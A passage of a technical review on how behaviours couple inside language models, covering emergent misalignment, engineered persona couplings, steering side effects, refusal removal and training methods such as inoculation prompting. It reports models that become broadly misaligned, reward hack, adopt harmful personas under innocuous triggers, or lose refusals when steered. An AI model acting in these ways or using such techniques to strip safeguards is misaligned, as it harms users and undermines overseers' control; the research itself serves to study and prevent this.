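*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that four unrelated domains share a small set of directions in the model before any fine-tuning. Adding these directions to the original model made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned, and removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Removing them from the weight gradients made almost no difference (26.6%). As Chindemi and Grewe had warned, a shared direction in the activations is therefore not interchangeable with one in the weights.

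Retraining is another way to test how closely the broad and narrow behaviours depend on each other. When Wang and colleagues retrained their insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code, misalignment fell to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But after longer retraining, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The broad misalignment could therefore largely disappear while some of the narrow behaviour remained.

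This kind of recovery may be less robust than it looks. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to restore the model, and later risky training hardly affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the restored model again. They also tracked sudden rotations in the fine-tuned weights, which earlier work had proposed as an internal sign of emergent misalignment. These rotations did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

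### Coupling two behaviours on purpose

In all these cases, the coupling came from pretraining data that nobody can fully inspect. *Behavioral Couplings* avoids this problem by creating the coupling in the laboratory. The researchers invented three characters, each with two behaviours, A and B. One loves owls and acacia trees. Another is an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. The third, Ducky, explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends.

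The researchers had a language model write 1,000 documents about each character, such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and extracts from novels. They trained two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, to predict the next token in equal amounts of these documents and ordinary web text. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that displayed only A, such as questions about a favourite animal with answers that favoured owls.

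To isolate the coupling, they also ran each stage alone. Let $r_0$ be the rate of B in the original model, $r_D$ the rate after the documents, $r_A$ the rate after training on A, and $r_{DA}$ the rate after both. The part of B that depends on the combination is

$$(r_{DA} - r_D) - (r_A - r_0)$$

B did not appear in the original model or after either stage alone, but after both stages it appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model. A model trained only to express an interest in quantum mechanics began to name subjugating humanity as its goal.

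The table gives the results of the follow-up experiments, as percentages of answers.

| | Owl character | Quantum alien | Ducky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour A | Prefers owls | Prefers quantum research | Explains like a rubber duck |
| Behaviour B | Prefers acacias | Wants to conquer humanity | Discourages friendships |
| B after training on two alternatives to A | 0 and 9 | 0 and 10 | 4 and 0 |
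| B when a prompt asks for A | 56 | 47 | 45 |
| B when steering towards A, best setting | 60 | 90 | 70 |
| Same, with B's direction removed | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| A after training on B | 100 | 97 | 0 |
| Behaviour C | Prefers the city of Gumi | Wants a Dyson sphere around Polaris | Recommends whisky for classmates |
| C after training on A | 100 | 71 | 64 |

Training on alternatives to A tests whether any further fine-tuning would bring out B. For the owl character, for instance, the researchers trained the model to prefer cats or eagles instead. The alternatives produced B at rates of 0% to 10%, compared with 49% to 93% after training on A in the same model. This test is less independent than it appears for the owl character, because the instructions for writing its documents state that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. The documents may therefore have taught the model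 not to choose acacias after training on eagles. The instructions for Ducky contain no such rule, which makes its low rates more convincing.

All of these rates come from ten test questions, usually with ten answers to each. The paper's error bars include the variation from sampling the same model again, but not the variation from repeating the training.

#### A chain through a shared behaviour

Couplings can also link behaviours that no document mentions together. The researchers added 1,000 documents per character that paired B with a new behaviour, C, and confirmed that A and C never appeared as traits of the same character anywhere in the collection. After training on A, the model also showed C, which neither the documents nor the training on A produced alone. In the most troubling case, Ducky's, a model trained only to explain science like a rubber duck recommended whisky as a birthday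 present for school classmates in 64% of its answers.

This makes the origin of a side effect hard to trace, because a search for documents that contain both A and C would find nothing. A further control would be to train the model on A after it has seen only the documents about B and C. If C did not appear, that would strengthen the claim that B provides the link. If it did, some other association between A and C would have to explain it.

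#### Changing A inside the network

The coupling also appears without fine-tuning on A. System prompts that asked for A without mentioning B produced B in about half the answers, but had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents. Steering towards A could also produce B. The researchers calculated a direction for A by subtracting the average activations for a contrasting behaviour from those for A. Adding this direction to the model's activations produced A and, in some layers and at some strengths, also B. Because steering changes internal activity directly, this shows that the coupling runs through the model's representation of A and is more than a coincidence in the output.

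The directions for A and B might simply overlap, so that adding one also adds some of the other. To test this, the researchers removed the overlap before steering:

$$v_A' = v_A - \frac{v_A\cdot v_B}{\lVert v_B\rVert^2}\,v_B$$

Adding the new direction $v_A'$ still produced B about as often as before, even though $v_A'$ is perpendicular to B's direction in the layer where it was added. The small differences in the table mean little, since each figure is the best of many settings and is probably based on ten answers.

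Linear overlap between these two directions therefore cannot explain all of the coupling. More likely, later layers respond to the representation of A by computing something that leads to B. That would still be coupling, and the two behaviours might still share weights, but an experimenter who looked only for overlapping directions would miss it. The researchers did not identify which weights or attention heads form the link, and they leave that to future work.

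The coupling also need not run both ways. Training on B brought out A almost every time for the owl character and the quantum alien, but never for Ducky. The researchers plausibly suggest that this is because the training answers for B discouraged friendships in ordinary prose, which repeatedly rewarded the model for not sounding like a rubber duck. If so, the training examples in that stage directly opposed A, and its absence would reveal little about whether the two behaviours are linked inside the model.

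Finally, the researchers tried to break the coupling between the two stages with an unlearning method that makes answers expressing B less likely. When they then trained the model on A, it learned A as usual and showed B in none of its answers. A developer could do this only after discovering B, which the model's ordinary behaviour would not have revealed. The test also measured only the output, so it doesn't show whether unlearning removed the link between A and B or only kept B out of the answers. Steering the unlearned model towards A while reading B from its activations would help to distinguish the two.

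## Changing internal activity and measuring behaviour

Training one behaviour and measuring others tests coupling in only one direction. In the reverse test, an experimenter keeps the weights fixed, weakens or strengthens one internal activity while the network runs, and measures how the target behaviour and others change. Several of the experiments on misaligned models used this method, but only to find the cause of one known effect. In other studies, experimenters alter many activities in turn and record everything that changes.

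### What ablation, erasure and steering change

Let $b$ be a direction of length 1 in the activations $h$. Ablation removes whatever lies along that direction, while steering adds a fixed amount $s$ of it:

$$h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (b\cdot h)\,b, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + s\,b$$

Suppose the reading $b\cdot h$ is 4 on one input and 6 on another. Ablation sets both readings to 0, so nothing later in the network can use the difference between them. Steering with $s = 3$ changes them to 7 and 9, which keeps the difference of 2, so a probe could still separate the inputs as well as before once its threshold was moved. An experimenter should therefore use ablation to test whether the network needs the information, and steering to test what happens when the activity is stronger or weaker than usual on every input.

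Erasure extends ablation to every direction that a given kind of probe could use. Erasing a property with 40 possible values may require removing dozens of directions, each of which also contains parts of other features, for the geometric reasons given earlier. Steering adds to the activations instead of removing anything, but it usually pushes them the same way at every word, including words where the activity would normally be absent.

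### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, ran an early version of the reverse test for language models. They tested whether Google's 2018 model BERT uses the grammatical properties that probes can read from it. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no new linear probe could clearly do better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well the model still predicted words. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

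The table shows results for edits made just before the model's final step. The input included the word the model had to output, so accuracy was about 94% before any removal. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Most common answer | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
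| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence that a probe can read a property the network doesn't use. A probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

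The phrase boundaries could still matter earlier in the network. When the researchers hid the words and removed phrase boundaries from the middle layers instead, accuracy fell. A finding that the network does not use a property therefore applies only to the layer where the experimenter removed it.

Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions lowered it by 82, so only 5 points of the drop are specific to grammatical relations. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so either edit destroys nearly everything in them. The evidence is much better for the 45 parts of speech, where the difference from random removal is 44 points. With the words hidden, removing the 12 parts of speech cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. This makes sense because knowing that a word is a conjunction leaves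 few candidates, compared with thousands for a noun.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these tests. In two of the three, removing random directions with the original method did more damage than removing the property's own directions. They then tried LEACE and mean projection. Mean projection removes one direction for each value of the property, running from the average activation for the other values to the average for that value. Each cell gives the model's word accuracy after removing the property and after removing the same number of random directions.

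| Property | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7, 4.7 | 79.5, 94.0 | 86.8, 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6, 4.9 | 65.4, 93.9 | 71.0, 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0, 90.2 | 86.9, 94.1 | 90.2, 94.0 |

BERT seems to use these properties, but far less than the first experiment suggested. Removing the 45 parts of speech now lowers BERT's score by 23 to 28 points more than the random removal does.

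Even this comparison probably overstates the effect of removing the directions between class averages. The control removes the same number of random directions, but activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction usually captures little of that variation. Removing 45 random directions from 768 takes away about 6% of an activation's squared length on average. Removing the directions between class averages may well take away more, so part of the effect could come from changing the activations by a larger amount. A stricter control would remove directions that belong to an unrelated property and change the activations by the same amount.

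Elazar and colleagues also checked whether each edit had removed only the intended property. They gave the model the correct labels for that property and retrained its final step, which should restore performance if no other information was lost. Performance was restored for five of the six properties. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so that edit must have destroyed other information as well.

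### Side effects among 67 behaviours

Amnesic probing measures the effect of one internal property on one output. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, August 2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected all the others. These are behaviours that a user might notice in an assistant, such as asking for clarification, using analogies, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests. The study tested two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion.

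For each behaviour, the researchers wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, one that called for the behaviour and one that discouraged it, and used the average difference in activations as the steering direction. They then steered the model in each direction at five strengths on 96 prompts, ranging from ambiguous requests to coding problems and angry complaints, and generated four answers each time, or about 128,000 per model. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, usually from 1 to 4.

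For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores for behaviour $j$ as they increased the steering towards behaviour $i$. The average slope over the prompts is the matrix entry $M_{ij}$. Since some behaviours tolerate stronger steering than others, they multiplied the slope by $w_i$, the width of the range they used for behaviour $i$:

$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i\,M_{ij}$$

If the empathy score rises by 5 points per unit of steering and the range is 0.04 units wide, the side effect is 0.2 points.

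Steering reliably changed the intended behaviour for 52 of the 67 directions in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. The researchers counted side effects only for these directions. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a significant side effect in 33% of pairs of steered and other behaviours in the smaller Gemma, 49% in the larger one and 50% in Qwen, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. Most were small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points, but between 7% and 23% exceeded half a point. In one of the largest, steering the smaller Gemma toward explaining its policies more clearly increased its tendency to volunteer suggestions by 1.09 points.

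A single pattern, running from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounts for about 64% of the variation in each matrix, so the thousands of couplings are not all separate. Steering a model to be more expansive makes it give more examples, more suggestions and more explanation together. Answer length alone accounts for at most 19% of the variation, so the pattern involves more than the judge's preference for long answers. About half of the individual side effects are due more to other factors than to this pattern.

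Random steering directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This would be a strong control if it covered more than six combinations and one random seed. The scores also need some caution because, although a second language model ranked the answers almost identically to the first, a human rater checked 15 behaviours and the agreement met the researchers' standard for only four.

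#### Effects that differ by direction

In many pairs of behaviours, steering either behaviour affected the other. In 18% to 26% of these pairs, depending on the model, the two effects had opposite signs. For example, steering the smaller Gemma towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Nearly all of these reversals passed a stricter test on the pair as a whole.

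Developers sometimes check a steering direction by calculating its cosine similarity to the directions for behaviours they want to protect. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot predict cases where steering toward behaviour A increases behaviour B but steering toward B decreases A. Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on held-out behaviours, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. Similarity to the refusal direction did not predict the effect on refusal at all. This counts against a simple form of the entanglement view, in which the overlap between two directions determines how strongly the behaviours affect each other. It does not show how well shared weights would predict the same effects.

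#### Forecasting from the unsteered model

The researchers then tried to predict the matrix without steering. They recorded the activations during 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers per model and learned two things from them: a linear probe $r_j$ for each behaviour at a later layer, and a table of numbers $W$ that predicts the later activations from those at the layer where steering takes place. Their forecast is

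$$\hat M_{ij} = (Wv_i)\cdot r_j$$

where $v_i$ is the steering direction. $W$ carries the push forward to the later layer, and the probe estimates how much of behaviour $j$ the push contains.

This forecast can represent opposite effects because a behaviour's steering direction and its probe can point in different directions. Suppose $W$ changes nothing, the steering directions for A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their probes are (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1). Steering towards A then raises the reading of B by 0.5, and steering towards B lowers the reading of A by 0.5.

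The table shows how well several methods ranked a behaviour's side effects without using any measurements of that behaviour. The figures are rank correlations averaged over the behaviours that a probe could reliably detect.

| Method | Gemma, 4 billion | Gemma, 12 billion | Qwen, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of steering directions | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Forecast from the unsteered model | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
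| Copying the most similar behaviour already measured | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Estimated limit set by measurement noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The forecast's correlations were below 0.4, and they fell to between 0.22 and 0.30 when Ong and colleagues included all 67 behaviours. Their description of the side effects as "remarkably forecastable" overstates these results.

They focus more on predicting whether a behaviour will rise or fall. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. But cosine similarity got 66% to 75% right on its own largest predictions, and the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error in every model. When the forecast correctly flagged a large effect, it got the direction right at least 90% of the time,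 but it flagged only about a fifth of the large effects. The forecast is an easy way to decide what to test first, but most of the testing is still needed.

### Which behaviours move most

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, started from interventions that developers might actually want. They steered three small models to reduce hallucination (stating things that are unsupported or contradict the prompt) and to reduce demographic bias. They also removed refusal, as someone trying to bypass a model's safeguards would. They used five steering methods and measured the results on 18 datasets. Their summary of the side effects is

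$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

where $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ and the sum covers the $n$ datasets that the steering did not target. They call this quantity entanglement, although it measures coupling of any origin. Squaring the changes keeps rises and falls from cancelling, but it also means that random variation in the scores always adds to the total.

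Whatever the researchers steered, the largest changes were in social behaviour (such as flattering the user or prolonging the conversation) and normative judgement (moral dilemmas and political opinions). Both changed by more than 10 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by about 5 in the other two models, while reasoning changed by less than 2.

Part of this contrast may come from differences between the tests. The social questions allow free answers, and a slight change of tone can push such an answer over a judge's threshold, while the main reasoning questions are multiple choice. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in the political test the model only has to agree with one of two opinions, and its results still changed a great deal.

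The direction of the changes was hard to predict. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers up to 28% to the left and Llama's up to 25% to the right. Removing refusal badly damaged Llama's answers to moral questions but hardly affected Qwen's.

The side effects also depended on how the researchers had obtained and applied the steering direction. Two methods made Llama state fewer unsupported facts, but one made it contradict the prompt less often and the other made it do so more often. If "less hallucination" were a single internal activity coupled to other behaviours, both methods should have had similar side effects. An experimenter therefore needs to test several independently obtained directions before drawing conclusions about the behaviour rather than about one direction.

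Siu and colleagues also tested conditional steering, which acts only when a prompt resembles its target prompts. On refusal, it kept most of the intended effect with much smaller side effects. This is useful in practice but provides little evidence about coupling, because steering can't cause side effects on prompts where it isn't applied.

### Behaviours that seem to act upstream

Some activities may affect many others while being affected by few. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, looked for such "upstream" behaviours among five kinds of refusal: harmful requests, copyright, sexual content, deception and violations of policy. For each kind, they compared a model's activations when the prompt told it to comply with those when it told the model to follow safety rules. They kept the two main directions along which the differences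 varied, removed them from the activations, and measured the change in this margin:

$$\mu = \log P(\text{refuse}) - \log P(\text{comply})$$

In Llama-3-8B, removing the directions for one kind of request changed the margin by an average of 4.06 for that kind and 3.71 for the other kinds. A change of 4 multiplies or divides the odds of refusing by about 55. The results for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B were similar, so none of these edits was specific to its target.

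The researchers identified upstream behaviours by adding up each category's effects on the others and subtracting the others' effects on it. In Gemma-2-9B, deception and policy violations affected other categories more than they were affected, while the reverse was true of harmful requests and sexual content. Large effects occurred mainly when two categories' directions overlapped heavily and the removed directions also lay close to those that track whether the model refuses or complies. Overlap alone did not reliably predict the size of an effect.

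That last finding suggests a simpler explanation than one category acting on another. All five categories end in the same choice, and the directions that the researchers removed still contained part of the general signal for that choice. They removed this shared signal when they measured overlap, but not when they intervened. A category could therefore look upstream just because its two directions contained more of the shared signal. To show that one category acts on another, the researchers would have to remove the shared signal first, then change one category and track the change into the other's representation at a later layer.

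If B's score responds twice as strongly as A's to any disturbance, A will also seem to influence B more than B influences A. In Ong and colleagues' matrices, the measured behaviour alone accounted for 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of effects, while the steered behaviour alone accounted for 5% to 15%. Dividing each effect by the measured behaviour's average response to all interventions would remove much of this difference.

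Sharma and colleagues report that removing random directions had effects 147 to 319 times smaller. As with amnesic probing, this control is weaker than it sounds, because removing two random directions out of several thousand barely changes the internal activity.

### Too strong a dose

An intervention that damages a model overall will lower its scores on many behaviours, which can look like widespread coupling. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 different traits at strengths from 1 to 20. The trait became more visible as the strength rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Steered answers averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance across all trials, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 when the researchers simply asked two models to show the trait.

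Testing only the highest strength could therefore lead an experimenter to conclude that a direction suppresses its own trait, while testing only the lowest might miss a real side effect.

Researchers can steer a model at several strengths and check the quality of the text at each. Ong and colleagues kept the steering within the range where the text was no more than 20% more surprising than usual under the original model's probabilities and did not become repetitive. Within that range, a straight line fit most of the responses reasonably well. They also report that they steered three behaviours in the smaller Gemma 2.5 times harder than their later measurements would have allowed, although these contributed only about 3% of that model's total side effects.

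Siu and colleagues used a different limit, discarding any setting that changed the next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than 0.1 in KL divergence. When they dropped this limit, side effects often more than doubled for refusal and hallucination, but the intended effects grew too. Side effects should therefore be compared at equal success on the target. Suppose a weak setting raises the target behaviour by 10 points and another behaviour by 2. If a stronger setting of the same direction raises them by 20 and 4, the side effect has only grown in proportion to the intended effect. If it raises them by 20 and 12, the side effect has grown faster, so the stronger setting has begun to disrupt something else.

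### Activations unlike any the model normally has

An edit of moderate strength can also mislead if it produces activations that the later layers have never processed. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the reading along $b$ lies between 4 and 6 on all ordinary inputs. Ablation sets it to 0, far outside that range. If the target behaviour then fails, the network may have needed the information, or the later layers may respond badly to a zero. Setting the reading to its average of 5 removes the same information but stays within the range. If the behaviour persists at 5 but fails at 0, the damage came from the unusual value.

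One method in *SteeringSafety* moves the reading to its average on examples without the behaviour instead of to zero. Another option is to copy the value from a different input. The network does produce each copied value, but its combination with the rest of the activations may still be unusual.

Probes can fail on edited activations too. Ong and colleagues trained theirs on ordinary text and note that steering may push activations outside the range of that training text. When they gave the probes the actual change caused by steering instead of the forecast change, predictions improved clearly in only one of the three models. Yet new readouts, fitted to the measured side effects, ranked the effects of an unseen steering direction with a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70. So the steered activations contained much information that the ordinary probes decoded incorrectly, though some of the improvement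 surely came from fitting the new readouts directly to side effects.

If a probe's reading for B does not change after an edit, that is weak evidence that B is unchanged. The experimenter can check the probe on edited activations where the change in B is known, for instance by steering B upward and confirming that both the probe's reading and B in the output increase.

### Compensation for an ablation

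When an ablation removes part of a network, other parts may compensate, which researchers call self-repair. This hides coupling by making the ablation's effect smaller than the removed part's normal contribution. For example, suppose one attention head normally adds 3 to an answer's score and a second adds 0, but the second adds 2 whenever the first is ablated. Ablating the first head then lowers the score by only 1. If the experimenter also holds the second head at its normal output of 0, the score drops by the full 3.

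Elazar and colleagues saw something like self-repair when they removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one layer of BERT and trained new probes on the layers after it. When the words were visible and the removal was in one of the first seven layers, later layers recovered most of the information, and probe accuracy ended 6 to 13 percentage points below normal. After removals in higher layers, it ended 17 to 46 points below. When the words were hidden, the pattern reversed. After a removal at the second layer, later probes reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, close to the 32% from always giving the most common answer.

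Such recovery does not prove that other components changed their behaviour in response. The removal stopped linear probes from reading the parts of speech, but may have left the information in a form that later layers could convert back.

An experimenter can train a probe on every layer after the edit to check whether the removed property has returned. If it has, the next step is to remove it again wherever it reappears. One method that Siu and colleagues tested removes the direction everywhere from the start, taking it out of the input to every layer and out of everything the attention heads and other units add. This prevents recovery along that direction, but it is a much larger edit, so the matched control has to remove an unrelated direction in all the same places.

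## Training methods that try to keep activities apart

Several training methods aim to teach a model the target behaviour while changing little else. If a model trained this way learns the target just as well while another internal activity stays the same, the task did not require that activity to change, and any coupling seen with other methods came from how the network was trained. A failure is harder to interpret, because a better method might still succeed.

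Both halves of that condition need measuring, since a learning rate of zero would prevent every side effect. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared methods in nine setups where each training example showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as answering in French and giving dangerous advice about extreme sports. To choose between versions of a method, they used the score

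$$\frac{D - D_0}{D_{\text{safe}} - D_0} - \frac{U - U_0}{U_{\text{harm}} - U_0}$$

Here $D$ and $U$ measure the wanted and unwanted traits, and $D_0$ and $U_0$ are their values before training. $D_{\text{safe}}$ comes from training on examples with only the wanted trait, and $U_{\text{harm}}$ from ordinary training on both. The researchers limited each fraction to between 0 and 1. A model that learns nothing scores 0 (0 − 0), as does one that learns both traits fully (1 − 1), so only selective learning gets a high score.

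The researchers had combined most of these traits themselves. It was already clear that a model can speak French without recommending dangerous stunts, so separating the two mainly shows that a method works. Emergent misalignment is a better test of coupling because none of the training examples contain the broad misbehaviour.

### Penalising changes in the output

The simplest method adds a penalty for departing from the original model:

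$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ are the next-token probabilities of the model in training and of the original. Riché and colleagues usually calculated the penalty on 1,000 ordinary instructions with answers that showed neither trait. The model could change freely on the task examples but paid for any change that spread to the ordinary ones.

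This penalty performed worst overall among the existing methods, even after the researchers picked the best of three values of $\lambda$ for each setup, probably because it treats all spreading alike. A model that learns to answer everything in French is penalised on every ordinary English instruction. Riché and colleagues argue that such penalties look better in tests where the wanted behaviour is narrow and the unwanted one broad, because any method that limits generalisation succeeds in those tests.

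The penalty also compares only outputs. If B changes inside the network without affecting the next-token probabilities on the chosen instructions, the penalty stays at zero.

### Confining what each example can change

Gradient routing controls which weights learn from which examples. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, replaced an activation $a$ during training with

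$$x = m\,a + (1-m)\,\mathrm{sg}(a)$$

where sg passes the value of $a$ forward but blocks its gradient. The value of $x$ is always $a$, so the network computes the same output whatever the mask $m$. With $m = 1$, the weights behind $a$ learn from the example as usual. With $m = 0$, they learn nothing from it through that activation.

The researchers first trained an autoencoder to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the second, and added a penalty that kept the numbers small. The main decoder could rebuild all ten digits from the 32 numbers. A separate decoder, trained only on the second half, rebuilt 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every 0 to 4. Ordinary training doesn't separate the digits. An autoencoder trained on only five of them learned an encoding from which the other five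 could also be rebuilt with low error. Since the routed autoencoder could still rebuild all ten digits, the task did not require them to share features.

The separation was less clean in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers, and deleted those units after training. The loss rose by 1.687 on a collection of biology texts and by 1.939 on ordinary web text, so the deleted units had also contributed a lot to predicting ordinary text. They then fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on ordinary text and retrained it on two of the biology texts. The loss was still 0.182 above its original value on biology, but only 0.032 above on ordinary text. An increase of 0.182 means the model gives the correct token about 17% less probability on average, a modest difference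 after such a large deletion.

Routing also affects unlabelled content, an effect the researchers call absorption. When they routed the token "California" to a single activation, the tokens most closely aligned with that activation included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Florida". Features learned for the routed examples also reduce the error on related ones, which leaves little signal for learning those features elsewhere, much as in gradient starvation.

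Absorption helps when labels are incomplete. The researchers trained a small model on children's stories and labelled only some of the stories that mentioned forests or trees. Routing the labelled stories to particular units and then deleting those units reduced the model's ability to predict forest stories more than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. But the more stories they routed, the worse the model became at predicting all the other stories. The researchers concede that if two capabilities depend on each other, removing one may necessarily harm the other.

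### Removing a direction or supplying it

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. As Riché and colleagues describe it, the experimenter finds the directions along which fine-tuning moves the activations, and a person or a language model picks out those that represent an unwanted concept. The experimenter then repeats the fine-tuning with these directions ablated from the activations. The ablation also removes these directions from the gradient during backpropagation, so the weights before the ablated layer get no training signal to use them. After training, the experimenter stops the ablation.

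The earlier example of a general and a narrow feature, with sensitivities of 1 and 0.1, shows how this might slow training. An ordinary gradient step raises the score of a wrong answer by $1.01\eta$, almost entirely through the general feature. If the experimenter removes that feature, a step raises the score by only $0.01\eta$. The model can still learn the narrow task, but needs about a hundred times as many steps at the same learning rate. Real features may differ much less in sensitivity.

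Riché and colleagues found that CAFT offered a worse trade-off on average than the two methods described next. They did not replicate CAFT exactly, because they took the directions from a model trained only on the unwanted trait, using different data. The choice of directions seems to matter a lot, since removing persona directions throughout fine-tuning eliminated misalignment in the earlier result.

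*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) takes the opposite approach. Its method, preventative steering, adds the direction of the unwanted trait during training and stops adding it afterwards. Chen and colleagues obtain the direction from contrasting prompts, as Ong and colleagues did for their steering experiments.

Suppose the training examples have a score of 1 on the unwanted trait and steering already supplies 0.9. Training only has to add the remaining 0.1, so the score is 0.1 once the steering stops. If the examples are also in French, steering doesn't reduce the error on French, so the model learns French as usual. But if the steering direction also produces part of the wanted behaviour, the model will learn less of that too.

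Preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave the best trade-offs among the four existing methods Riché and colleagues tested. The confidence intervals were wide, and the results varied greatly between setups.

### Inoculation prompts and what brings the trait back

Inoculation prompting uses words instead of a direction. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added a system prompt to the training examples to elicit the unwanted trait, then removed the prompt at test time. In one experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 used capitals but still answered in English when tested without the prompt. It used capitals less often than it did after ordinary training, though a smaller Qwen model showed no such drop.

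In a test on emergent misalignment, researchers trained a model on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When the prompt was removed, the model still wrote insecure code, but it gave far fewer misaligned answers to unrelated questions than a model trained without it. A similar prompt that mentioned writing code but not errors had no such effect, so the meaning of the prompt matters.

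Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which weakens the pressure to change the model in general. If the prompt raises the probability of a training token from 0.01 to 0.5, the error signal falls from 0.99 to 0.5. In a two-stage experiment, they first trained a model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob". That sentence then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, as their explanation predicts. The inoculation effect was weaker in a similar test with "Alice" and capital letters.

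Inoculation also seems to work outside small experiments. Riché and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning. The misalignment came from reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

However, the misalignment often comes back under other prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested GPT-4.1 models that had been inoculated during training on insecure code. Harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" led these models to give misaligned answers. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

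The researchers also trained models on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, together with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used the format of those 90 examples. Inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models. When the researchers put the instruction back at test time, the rate rose to nearly 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back.

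Methods other than inoculation can have the same problem. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions, but 22.3% of the time when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Dubiński and colleagues also found misalignment in GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. These models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time under a similar teaching prompt.

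The source of the training answers makes some difference. When GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions, restoring the inoculation prompt led to misaligned answers about 12% of the time if the model had written its own training answers, and about 22% if another model had written them. Training on its own answers also stopped harmless and opposite prompts from causing any misalignment. Qwen3-32B did not benefit in the same way.

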